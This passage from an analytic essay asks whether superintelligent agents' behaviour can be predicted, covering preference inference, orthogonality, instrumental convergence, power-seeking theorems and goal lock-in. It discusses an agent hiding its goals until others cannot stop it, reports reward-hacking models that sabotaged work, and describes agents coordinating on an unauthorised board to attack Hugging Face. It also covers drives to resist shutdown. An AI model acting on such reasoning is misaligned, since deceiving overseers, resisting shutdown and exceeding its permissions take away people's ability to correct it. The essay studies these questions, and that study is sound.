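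He then imagined a Martian and a human competing to make a prediction. They watch a woman answer the telephone and hear her say that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and that he should buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by an enormous calculation that covers every vehicle on the route. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian that did not know about beliefs and desires.

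The human predicts so well because they already know a lot about dinners, bosses and marriages. An observer who overheard the same call without knowing what people want would have no basis for a prediction. We would lack the Martians' physics when predicting a superintelligence, and we might also lack the human's background knowledge.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the editor John Campbell's reply: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't make up the thoughts of a character who is much cleverer than the author. Vinge came to believe that minds greater than ours would take the whole future beyond human understanding.

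*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, explains why this doesn't follow. Yudkowsky can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky's best guess at either player's next move is whatever move looks best to Yudkowsky. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, he can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, whereas an astronomer has to know where Mars is now to predict where it will be next year.

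Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a chess program to make the same point in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), on a page called *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a program far stronger than any human player, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI systems that act in the real world become smarter, it will become harder to predict their actions but easier to predict that they will get what they are aiming for.

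Someone can be unsure about every move in a game but sure about the result, even though the moves determine the result. *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Suppose that an amateur estimates, in each position, how likely the chess computer Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those estimates as the probabilities. The amateur has the same expectations about the next move of either machine, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue.

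Suppose the amateur gives a total probability of 2% in every position to moves that look like blunders. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of playing at least one of them (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and most of these moves will be as bad as they look. But if Deep Blue plays one, the amateur should conclude that it was a good move after all. This is because RandomBlue chooses its moves using the amateur's estimates, which reflect an ignorance of chess that Deep Blue does not share.

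A reader who commented on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, objected that you can also predict the result against a player who moves at random, even though you can't predict the moves. You can predict that you will win, and the more surprising the moves are, the surer you become. The reader was right that surprising moves alone are not a sign of intelligence. Many mindless processes also take an unpredictable route to a predictable end. A pinball rolls to the bottom of the machine whichever bumpers it hits. But if someone fixes a shelf across the machine, the ball will stop on the shelf, whereas a driver who finds a road closed will take another one. A forecaster who knows the driver's goal can therefore predict the result despite obstacles the forecaster doesn't know about.

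The forecast that Stockfish will win also depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. If Stockfish plays an exact copy of itself, knowing that both are trying to win doesn't help to predict the winner. The forecast also depends on the program having no options outside the game. In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Yudkowsky noted that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody could list everything a superintelligence might do in the world at large.

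A successful forecast based on an agent's goals covers only what the agent cares about. Someone who knows that Stockfish will win still can't say how many pawns will be left on the board, because Stockfish isn't trying to finish with any particular number. If a superintelligence's goal concerns the Sun, knowing the goal may be enough to predict what happens to the Sun. But if its goal is to prove theorems, the Sun's future may be a side effect of how the superintelligence gets energy, and would be about as hard to predict as the number of pawns.

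### One law for every planet, a different goal for each agent

The motion of the planets follows an equation of the form

x′ = F(x)

where x lists the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and x′ is the rate at which these change. F is the same for every planet. An astronomer can learn it by watching Mars and then apply it to a planet that somebody discovered yesterday.

In decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act a that has the highest expected utility:

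EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s. P(s | a) is the probability that the agent gives to outcome s if it does a, and U is its utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. To predict the choice, a forecaster needs the agent's utility function, its beliefs and the list of acts open to it. The formula is the same for every rational agent, but U is not, and a forecaster who has carefully worked out one agent's U can't assume that the next agent has the same one. (F also governs the agent's atoms, but using it that way requires the agent's complete physical state.)

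Suppose two civilisations live around identical copies of the Sun and have the same physics and machines. Each can leave its sun alone, remove gas slowly as in Harry's simulation, or try to strip away 95% of the gas within a billion years, which would leave too little for hydrogen fusion to continue. Both think stripping has an even chance of success and that a failed attempt would leave the sun unchanged. The first civilisation wants its sun to burn hydrogen for as long as possible, while the second wants as much gas as possible for raw material.

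| Act | Expected years of hydrogen burning | Expected gas, as a share of the sun's mass |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the sun alone | 4.7 billion | 0% |
| Remove gas slowly | 5.1 billion | 12.5% |
| Try to strip the gas | 2.85 billion | 47.5% |

The first civilisation removes gas slowly, and its sun burns hydrogen for another 5.1 billion years. The second tries to strip the gas and, if it succeeds, has no sun left in a billion years. An astronomer who knew all about their physics and technology, but not their goals, would have no reason to expect one result over the other.

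An agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs. If the second civilisation thought that stripping had only a 10% chance of success, it would expect 9.5% of the sun's mass from the attempt, less than the 12.5% from slow removal. It would then choose slow removal, as the first civilisation does, and an observer would see the same thing happen to both suns, even though one civilisation wanted to preserve its sun and the other would have taken it apart if it could.

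### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

Knowing an agent's beliefs would help to separate those two civilisations. But the problem goes deeper, because an agent may also be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what an observer can conclude in that case. They divided an agent into a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. If π is the behaviour, then

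p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy π and has to infer both its planner p and its reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

A chess player who could take a queen for nothing, and leaves it alone, is a small example. The pairs below all produce this behaviour:

- The player gives leaving the queen a value of 1 and taking it a value of 0, and picks the move with the highest value.
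- The player gives leaving the queen a value of −1 and taking it a value of 0, and picks the move with the lowest value.
- The player gives both moves a value of 0, and always leaves queens alone out of habit.

Most people would prefer the explanation that the player wants to win and didn't notice the queen. Watching more games doesn't rule out the other explanations, since each can be extended to cover every move the player ever makes.

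Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Any pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, which sets a minimum length, and the odd explanations in the list are barely longer than that. The sensible explanation is probably much longer because it has to describe the agent's mistakes. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of what people want has to include facts like this. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to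 the program.

Even if all these explanations fit the behaviour equally well, it matters to a forecaster which is true, especially if the agent is still improving. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and such an observer can predict it without knowing its goals. A real forecaster has seen only some of what an agent does and has to guess the rest. The agent may also become better at choosing. If the chess player learned always to pick the move with the highest value, the player in the first explanation would still leave the queen, while the one in the second would start taking it.

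The result applies to observers who assume nothing about how the agent plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that modest assumptions would be enough to narrow the possibilities. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, which they could not do without some shared assumptions. A common one in computer science is that an agent chooses each act with a probability proportional to

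exp(R(a))

so that it usually picks better acts but sometimes makes mistakes. If a player leaves the queen 73% of the time and takes it 27% of the time, this implies that the player values leaving it more, by ln(73/27), or about 1. The opposite goal no longer fits. The weakness of this assumption is that it treats mistakes as random. If a person makes the same mistake every day, the observer will conclude that it is what the person wants.

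A superintelligence might be easier to predict than a person, because it would presumably make fewer mistakes in pursuing its goals, and an observer could more safely assume that it does what serves them. However, it might also know that somebody is watching. An agent that wants to take a star apart, and expects others to stop it if they find out, has a reason to act as if it had no such goal until it is strong enough that they can't. The assumptions that people share about one another may also not fit a mind with a very different history.

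Researchers can examine an AI system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the programs that scored its answers. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, and the researchers knew there was a hidden objective because they had planted it, whereas nobody has the answer in advance for a real system. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents in August 2026, it could describe their apparent motive only tentatively.

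### Asking what the makers want

A forecaster who can't read an agent's goals from its behaviour might be able to learn them from the people who built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this when he was a student. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: After the Singularity*, suggested that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that first built a superintelligence would settle everything that happened afterwards in a growing sphere around the Earth. (A higher-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes.)

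Bostrom developed the idea in *Singularity and Predictability* (1998), his reply to Vinge, which Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. He objected that if nobody could know anything about a world with superintelligence, nobody would have any reason to try to make that world turn out well. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence and so can influence its values, and that its technology will let it make the world fit those values. One could therefore predict the distant future by asking what the superintelligence's makers are likely to want.

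Bostrom expected the list of plausible values to be fairly short. Each value would have its own *attractor*, the state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Once a superintelligence had a given value, the world would move towards that value's attractor. A forecaster who knew the value might still struggle to describe the attractor. If the makers wanted as much pleasure as possible, for instance, the forecaster would have to work out what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, and whether the Sun would still exist.

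Predicting a superintelligence's behaviour from what its makers want is a sensible place to start, and much better than assuming that nothing can be known about the future. It would give astronomers something to investigate, since psychologists and historians know more about what people want than anyone knows about superintelligences. But it works only if the makers agree on what they want or one group prevails over the others. It also assumes, as Bostrom did, that a superintelligence would keep its goals for billions of years.

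The assumption that the makers will give the superintelligence the values they intend is even more doubtful. Bostrom accepted that it might end up with unintended values, but said that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". In 1998 many people imagined that programmers would write a machine's goals into it directly. Engineers now produce most advanced AI systems by training. They choose a measure and repeatedly adjust the system so that its behaviour scores better on it, but they do not choose the system's goals.

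The measure may be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It didn't finish the course, because it could get a high score by crashing round in circles. A program may also learn the wrong goal from a good measure. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had fitted the training equally well, so the researchers couldn't tell from the training scores which the program had learned.

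More recent systems show the same problem in more complex forms. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to sabotage work and hide their aims, without being trained to do either. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. How a system interprets a task can therefore affect what it learns from a reward.

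The researchers in these experiments found an easy remedy for the problem they had caused, so the results do not show that makers will always fail. Better methods may close more of the gap between what makers intend and what they get. But for now, a forecaster who relies on the makers' wishes also needs to estimate how well the makers will control the result. Suppose the makers certainly want to preserve the Sun, and there is a 70% chance that their system ends up wanting what they want. Then the forecaster can be 70% confident that the system wants to preserve the Sun, but cannot use the makers' wishes to predict what it wants in the other 30% of cases.

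### Whether intelligence narrows final goals

Bostrom has always denied that all sufficiently intelligent minds would come to want the same things. If they did, their makers' intentions would matter less. In 1998 he wrote that a superintelligence might have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though it was hard to see why anyone would build one. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he stated the general claim as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. As Petersen summarises it in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Bostrom worries that this leaves no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share our goals and values.

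The best argument for the thesis comes from how the formula for expected utility combines goals and planning. An agent has to predict the outcomes of its acts and search for the best one, and this is equally difficult whatever its utility function U is. If a programmer replaces U with −U, the same predictions and search will find the acts the old agent would have liked least. Setting a chess program to lose is a similar change, and the program may need just as much skill to lose to a player who is also trying to lose. Making the search more powerful does not seem to change U at any point.

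The argument works best for agents whose goals are a separate part that somebody can swap, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be such an agent. A few combinations of intelligence and goals are also clearly impossible or unstable. A very simple mind can't have a goal it can't represent, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom allows for such exceptions with the words "more or less".

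Those who expect convergence start from the idea that some things are objectively right or wrong. If so, a mind much better than ours at finding truths should be better at finding moral truths. And if understanding that something is wrong gives any rational being a reason not to do it, a superintelligence would act on what it found. Yudkowsky once held a view of this kind, arguing in a 1998 discussion with Bostrom that if something really was the moral thing to do, one could rely on superintelligent minds to recognise it. He later changed his mind and became one of the best-known defenders of orthogonality.

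The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example to support the idea that a final goal can be irrational. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort next Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much when it comes, so he isn't making a factual mistake, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, other preferences might be irrational too, and a more rational mind would have fewer such preferences.

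Bostrom can accept that the man is irrational in that sense, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The man could be excellent at all of these, and might arrange his life so that every painful operation fell on a Tuesday. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is what matters for forecasting, because an agent that has it will have large effects on the world whether or not philosophers would call the agent rational.

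Petersen argues for convergence without relying on moral facts. Bostrom himself emphasised that the goals people would want to give a superintelligence are too complicated to write down in advance. Petersen infers that the superintelligence would have to learn them, which would require it to reason about what its own goals should be. To make its goals coherent, it would have to weigh what it wants now against what it will want later. Petersen thinks it would see no sharp line between its own later goals and those of other agents, so this reasoning could lead it to take others into account, as ethics requires.

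This argument is more specific than the hope that clever minds will be good, because it describes a process that might produce that result. But the last step is uncertain. A company can revise its plans for consistency over many years without giving any weight to its competitors' aims, and it isn't clear why a superintelligence couldn't do the same. The argument also doesn't apply to a superintelligence whose goal is simple enough to need no learning, such as making park benches.

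Human history provides some evidence for convergence. Societies that once accepted slavery have come to condemn it, partly because of arguments. Deutsch, given his view of moral knowledge, would expect this to continue. However, the people who changed their minds shared the same biology and could often imagine themselves in the place of the enslaved. A mind without that background might understand the arguments and still not be moved by them. The evidence shows that reasoning can change what humans want, but it is too limited to support a forecast about minds in general.

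Orthogonality is the safer assumption for a forecaster, but it is only a claim about which minds are possible. It does not imply that all goals are equally likely. Developers will try to build some kinds of mind and not others, and even a flawed training process is more likely to produce some goals than others. The thesis implies only that a forecaster can't work out a mind's final goal just from knowing that it is very intelligent.

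Even if the believers in convergence are right, an astronomer would have to know what morality requires for the Sun. People who agree that future lives matter may disagree about whether to keep one star burning for as long as possible or use its gas to support more lives elsewhere. Morality may also permit both, in which case one perfectly moral civilisation could preserve its sun while another dismantled its own.

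## Regularities that hold whatever the goals

A civilisation that wants to preserve its sun and one that wants to take it apart both need energy, working machines and time. So a forecaster who doesn't know an agent's final goals may still be able to predict some of its instrumental goals, the things it wants because they help it achieve something else.

### Survival, resources and unchanged goals

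The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). One of his examples is a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He expected that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. He also expected it to break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them.

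In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. His list includes survival, more intelligence, better technology, more resources and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Agents have reason to keep their final goals because they judge any change to them by the goals they have now. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would resist a change that made it enjoy burning them, because it can foresee that it would burn them.

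Not every agent has reason to preserve its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press a left-hand button as often as possible. Each press of that button makes it want only to press the right-hand button, and each press of the right-hand button changes it back. If the agent insisted on keeping its goal, it could never press the left-hand button. Bostrom's thesis allows for such cases because it covers a wide range of goals and situations, not all of them, so testing it requires a way to count goals.

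### Nine agents in ten

Suppose an agent cares only about which end state it reaches, and it has two possible moves. The first switches it off permanently, which is one end state. The second lets it choose later among nine others. A forecaster who knows nothing else about the agent's goals might model the utility of each state as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each of the ten states is then equally likely to be the best. The agent makes the first move only if being switched off is the best state, so there is a 90% chance that it makes the second.

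Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general theorem of this kind about agents that plan perfectly, and it doesn't require independent utilities. If any ten different utilities are rearranged among the ten states in every possible way, then in nine-tenths of the arrangements the highest falls on one of the nine states that the second move leaves open. So whatever goal one starts from, most rearrangements of it favour the second move.

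Turner and colleagues defined the power of a position as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent with one end state available gets 1/2 on average, and an agent that can choose between two gets 2/3. The best move for most goals does not always lead to more power in this sense. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3. The second move is best for two-thirds of goals, because going through the more powerful position can be a detour.

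The figure of nine in ten depends on how goals are distributed. If the nine open states are the same factory painted in nine colours, and no agent cares about colour, there are effectively only two options and the figure falls to one half. Real goals probably have patterns like this; for example, an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will also like one with 999,999.

The figure also depends on how one counts the options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland offers 81 end states and the rest of the world offers nine, the same calculation predicts that nine agents in ten will go to Dreamland. If that were right, designers could make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad thinks a sophisticated agent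 would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. If so, the fact that being switched off counts as only one state is not good evidence that agents would avoid it.

This is a serious objection to predicting behaviour by counting states. A defender could count only the differences that matter to the agent, but that requires knowing something about its goals. Thorstad adds that rearranging an agent's values does not show what values it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing made him unlikely to have those values. A forecaster needs to know how an agent acquired its goals, and the theorem does not cover this.

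### Valuing power and seeking it

Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will pursue. A billion dollars would help him with many of his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop on the way to gather resources.

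An agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Thorstad says he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's case also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, if promoting a goal means making success more likely, a second computer does not promote the goal of a chess program that is already certain to win.

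Gallow also calculated what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also found biases towards keeping the same desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last bias fits the case with nine open states, where the second move leads to a further choice.

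Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. A highly disruptive agent might leave less to chance by dying than by surviving, and an agent can't be sure what it will choose once it is more intelligent. Thorstad reports another of Gallow's arguments, that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. But Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes one world from how much it likes another, so the paperclip example counts against his calculation too.

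*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on random goals or any other distribution over goals. It uses premises about persistence to derive that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent. If the premises hold, the agent has an incentive to avoid being overridden, whatever it wants. The paper leaves open how large this incentive is. A forecaster needs to know, because a small incentive may not outweigh the agent's other reasons.

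The incident that METR investigated provides some evidence about existing systems. During a security test in July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, said in an interview that the agents had tried hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour. However, the agents came from one company and had similar tasks, so the incident shows that some goals can lead to such behaviour, but not that most do.

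### When one position gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looked for a definition of power that doesn't depend on particular goals or environments. Each plan open to an agent gives every possible outcome some probability, and decision theorists call such a list of probabilities a lottery. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

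An agent that maximises expected utility can never do worse in the more powerful position, and for some goals it will do better. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, almost every agent will choose the larger set, and will accept some loss or risk to get it. This supports the claim about survival, because an agent that stays alive can always do nothing, so it can usually get whatever would have happened if it had died, as well as other outcomes.

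Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so this definition rarely ranks them. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. His proof uses an example with ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

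An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because 3/12 is more than 1/9. To predict which position an unknown agent will choose, a forecaster has to know which kind of agent is more common.

Tarsney concluded that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. The argument is much less useful for prediction in a world with many other agents, where seeking power is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it wants.

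An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. In one of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends order a pizza and each would give way to any request, so each has complete power over the toppings. Thorstad does not discuss Tarsney's analysis, but one of his objections to Turner and colleagues also applies to it, namely that an agent could want power in this sense to benefit humanity. Tarsney accepts this, and leaves open whether future AI systems will have anything like random goals.

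### Selection for expansion

Competition can make behaviour predictable even if most agents want something else. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of colonists of equal size, and 999 of them are content to stay that size. The remaining group doubles every 10,000 years. After 100,000 years it is 1,024 times its original size and outnumbers the rest combined. After 200,000 years it makes up 99.9% of the total.

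The economist Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He argued that selection may eventually determine how colonists behave at the frontier, even though the preferences of advanced civilisations seem impossible to know. Colonists who stop to enjoy each new place fall behind, so those at the frontier are descendants of the ones who moved on. Hanson used this to predict how long colonists would stay at each stop, how many ships they would send out and how fast the ships would fly. The title refers to the danger that competing colonists will use up whatever they find to reach the next place first.

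The argument holds only if descendants behave much like their ancestors, some groups expand faster than others, and nobody can enforce a limit on expansion. It is less useful for predicting what people do behind the frontier, where no unclaimed territory is left.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three colleagues model expanding civilisations using three numbers, none of which describes a goal. Two describe how often the civilisations appear as the universe ages, and one describes how fast they expand. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. These estimates depend on the disputed explanation that humans appeared so early in the history of the universe because expanding civilisations will leave no room for latecomers.

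### A thousand civilisations

Ćirković notes that even the keenest supporters of the idea that civilisations colonise space do not claim that all or most of them will. They don't need to, because one exception is enough, as in Deutsch's reply to pessimists about humanity's future. This is the non-exclusivity argument, and Ćirković cites the physicist David Brin and Hanson for it. If there are N independent civilisations and each expands with probability p, the probability that none does is

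(1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 1,000 civilisations has an independent 1% chance of expanding, the probability that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. So at least one will almost certainly expand, even though any particular civilisation almost certainly won't. The expected number is ten, and there is about a 96% chance that the actual number will be between 4 and 16.

The forecast is about the population of civilisations. The calculation still gives any particular civilisation a 1% chance of expanding, and it does not show which ones will.

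The argument fails if the civilisations' choices are not independent. Suppose some common cause, such as an argument that every advanced mind finds convincing, makes either all of them expand or none. If the probability that they all expand is 1%, each civilisation still has a 1% chance of expanding, but the chance that none does is 99%. In a less extreme case, where there is an even chance that a common obstacle stops everyone, the chance that nobody expands is still at least one half, however many civilisations there are.

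The argument also fails if one agent controls all the others. A thousand civilisations under one government make a single decision about expansion, so the forecaster again has to predict what one mind will choose.

### What game theory predicts

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two civilisations can reach an unclaimed region of 100 stars. Each can wait for better ships or rush there with the ships it has. Rushing reduces its gain by the equivalent of 20 stars. If they make the same choice, they share the region equally. If only one rushes, it takes everything. The table shows what a civilisation gains.

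| Its choice | The other waits | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 | 0 |
| Rush | 80 | 30 |

Each civilisation does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The prediction is the same whether the civilisations want the stars for music, mathematics or war, as long as both want stars and care about nothing else in the game. A civilisation that cared equally about its rival's share would wait, because waiting together produces the largest total.

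Many games have several equilibria. Suppose the two civilisations face the same choice again and again, and each values every round at δ times the round before. They could both follow the rule of waiting until the other rushes, and then rushing in every later round. Keeping to this rule gives each of them 50 a round. Breaking it gives 80 once and 30 from then on. Keeping to it is at least as good if

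50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 30δ/(1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.6. Two patient civilisations can therefore keep waiting for ever. But if each expects the other to rush in every round, rushing in every round is also an equilibrium, and there are many others. Patience makes these civilisations harder to predict, because impatient ones have fewer equilibria to choose from.

To predict which of several equilibria the players will reach, a forecaster needs to know what they expect of one another. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, and described the answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth stood out because of the culture they shared, not because of the rules of the game. Two superintelligences with different histories might have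 no such place in common, or might find one that no human forecaster would think of.

### One decision-maker

Bostrom used *singleton* in 2006 to mean a world order in which a single decision-making agency has effective control at the highest level. The agency could be a superintelligence, a dictatorship or a democratic world government. A singleton can prevent any threat to its position, so it does not have to expand to keep up with rivals. It can also stop its subjects from competing to expand.

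A singleton's goals therefore matter far more than the goals of any one competitor. If 1,000 groups compete for the Sun's energy and nobody can restrain them, a forecaster can expect somebody to use it, even if most of the groups would prefer to leave the Sun alone. If a singleton controls the solar system and wants the Sun left alone, nobody uses it. Instrumental convergence suggests that the singleton will want to keep its power, but it could use that power to protect the Sun or to take it apart.

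Distance blurs the difference between competition and a singleton. A government's orders would take about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so it could keep control only if its distant agents continued to share its goals. A civilisation might also be a singleton in its own galaxy but have rivals in others. The non-exclusivity argument could then apply to a population of singletons, each deciding for itself whether to expand.

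### Goals that last for billions of years

Human institutions change their aims as their members die and later generations reinterpret the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible to avoid this by preserving a detailed set of goals exactly. Institutions run by such systems could then pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

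Their argument relies on the fact that machines can copy digital information and correct it. Suppose a description of an agent's goals takes up a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would have about 1,000 errors after a year. If the agent keeps nine copies, compares them every year and restores each bit to the majority value, a bit goes permanently wrong only when at least five copies of it flip in the same year. The probability of this is about

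126 × (10⁻⁶)⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸

for each bit in each year. Over five billion years, the chance of even one wrong bit in the whole description is less than one in a billion.

Chaos magnifies an error in the Earth's predicted position, but the next comparison removes an error in the stored goals. If an agent preserves its goals in this way and has the power to carry them out, its distant future could be easier to forecast than a chaotic orbit, at least in the respects it cares about. Someone who knew that the agent wanted the Sun to burn hydrogen for as long as possible might predict the Sun's state in a billion years, but could not predict the Earth's position if the agent left its orbit alone.

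The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. It wouldn't hold if every copy, or the machine that compares them, had a design flaw. Even if the text is preserved, the agent may not keep interpreting it the same way. An agent instructed to preserve the Sun might remove half of its gas to make it last longer, and would then have to decide whether what remains still counts as the Sun. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that an institution could keep copies of the original minds and consult them about such questions, but those minds may never have considered them either.

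Agents might also choose to change their goals. Omohundro recognised exceptions to the drive to preserve them. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge so that others believed its threats. Deutsch, who thinks moral knowledge can grow, would expect a wise civilisation to leave room for correcting its aims. An agent that wanted to do whatever is morally right could keep that goal for ever and still change its behaviour whenever it changed its mind about morality. Discoveries can change behaviour too, as when Ćirković's imaginary civilisation learned that its universe's expansion was accelerating.

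To keep its goals for five billion years, an agent would also have to avoid accidents and enemies. For a 90% chance of success, its risk of losing those goals must stay below about 1 in 47,000 per million years. A singleton might achieve this by eliminating its rivals, but no agent can be sure that a stronger one will not arrive from elsewhere. Even if goals do become permanent, their content may depend on an election or war whose outcome nobody can forecast today.

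### What kind of laws these are

The result that nine in ten agents make the second move is a theorem about utilities and options, so it would also hold in a universe with different particles and a different speed of light. No experiment could refute it, but observers could find that real agents do not meet its conditions. By contrast, observing a signal that travelled faster than light would show that physicists had a law wrong.

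Selection, which isn't a law of physics either, works on anything that copies itself, passes on its traits and differs from its competitors in how fast it spreads, whether it is made of cells or computer programs. Lotka's argument that selection favours organisms that capture more energy also relied on competition rather than thermodynamics.

Physics still affects how these laws apply. The speed of light limits which civilisations can compete and how closely a central government can control its colonies, and the supply of energy limits how many copies of itself an agent can make. But a forecaster also needs to know how many independent agents there are, what options they have and how their goals vary. Those facts are not part of the laws of physics, and nobody knows any of them for civilisations elsewhere in the universe.

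## Whether the sky shows the work of minds or of nature

Astronomers can test part of Deutsch's argument without waiting five billion years, by looking for what civilisations elsewhere may already have done. Deutsch noted that the theory of stars predicts roughly what proportion of the Galaxy's stars should be each colour. Anyone who makes this prediction is assuming that intelligent beings have not been switching off too many of them. If the actual proportions were different, that could be evidence of intelligence.

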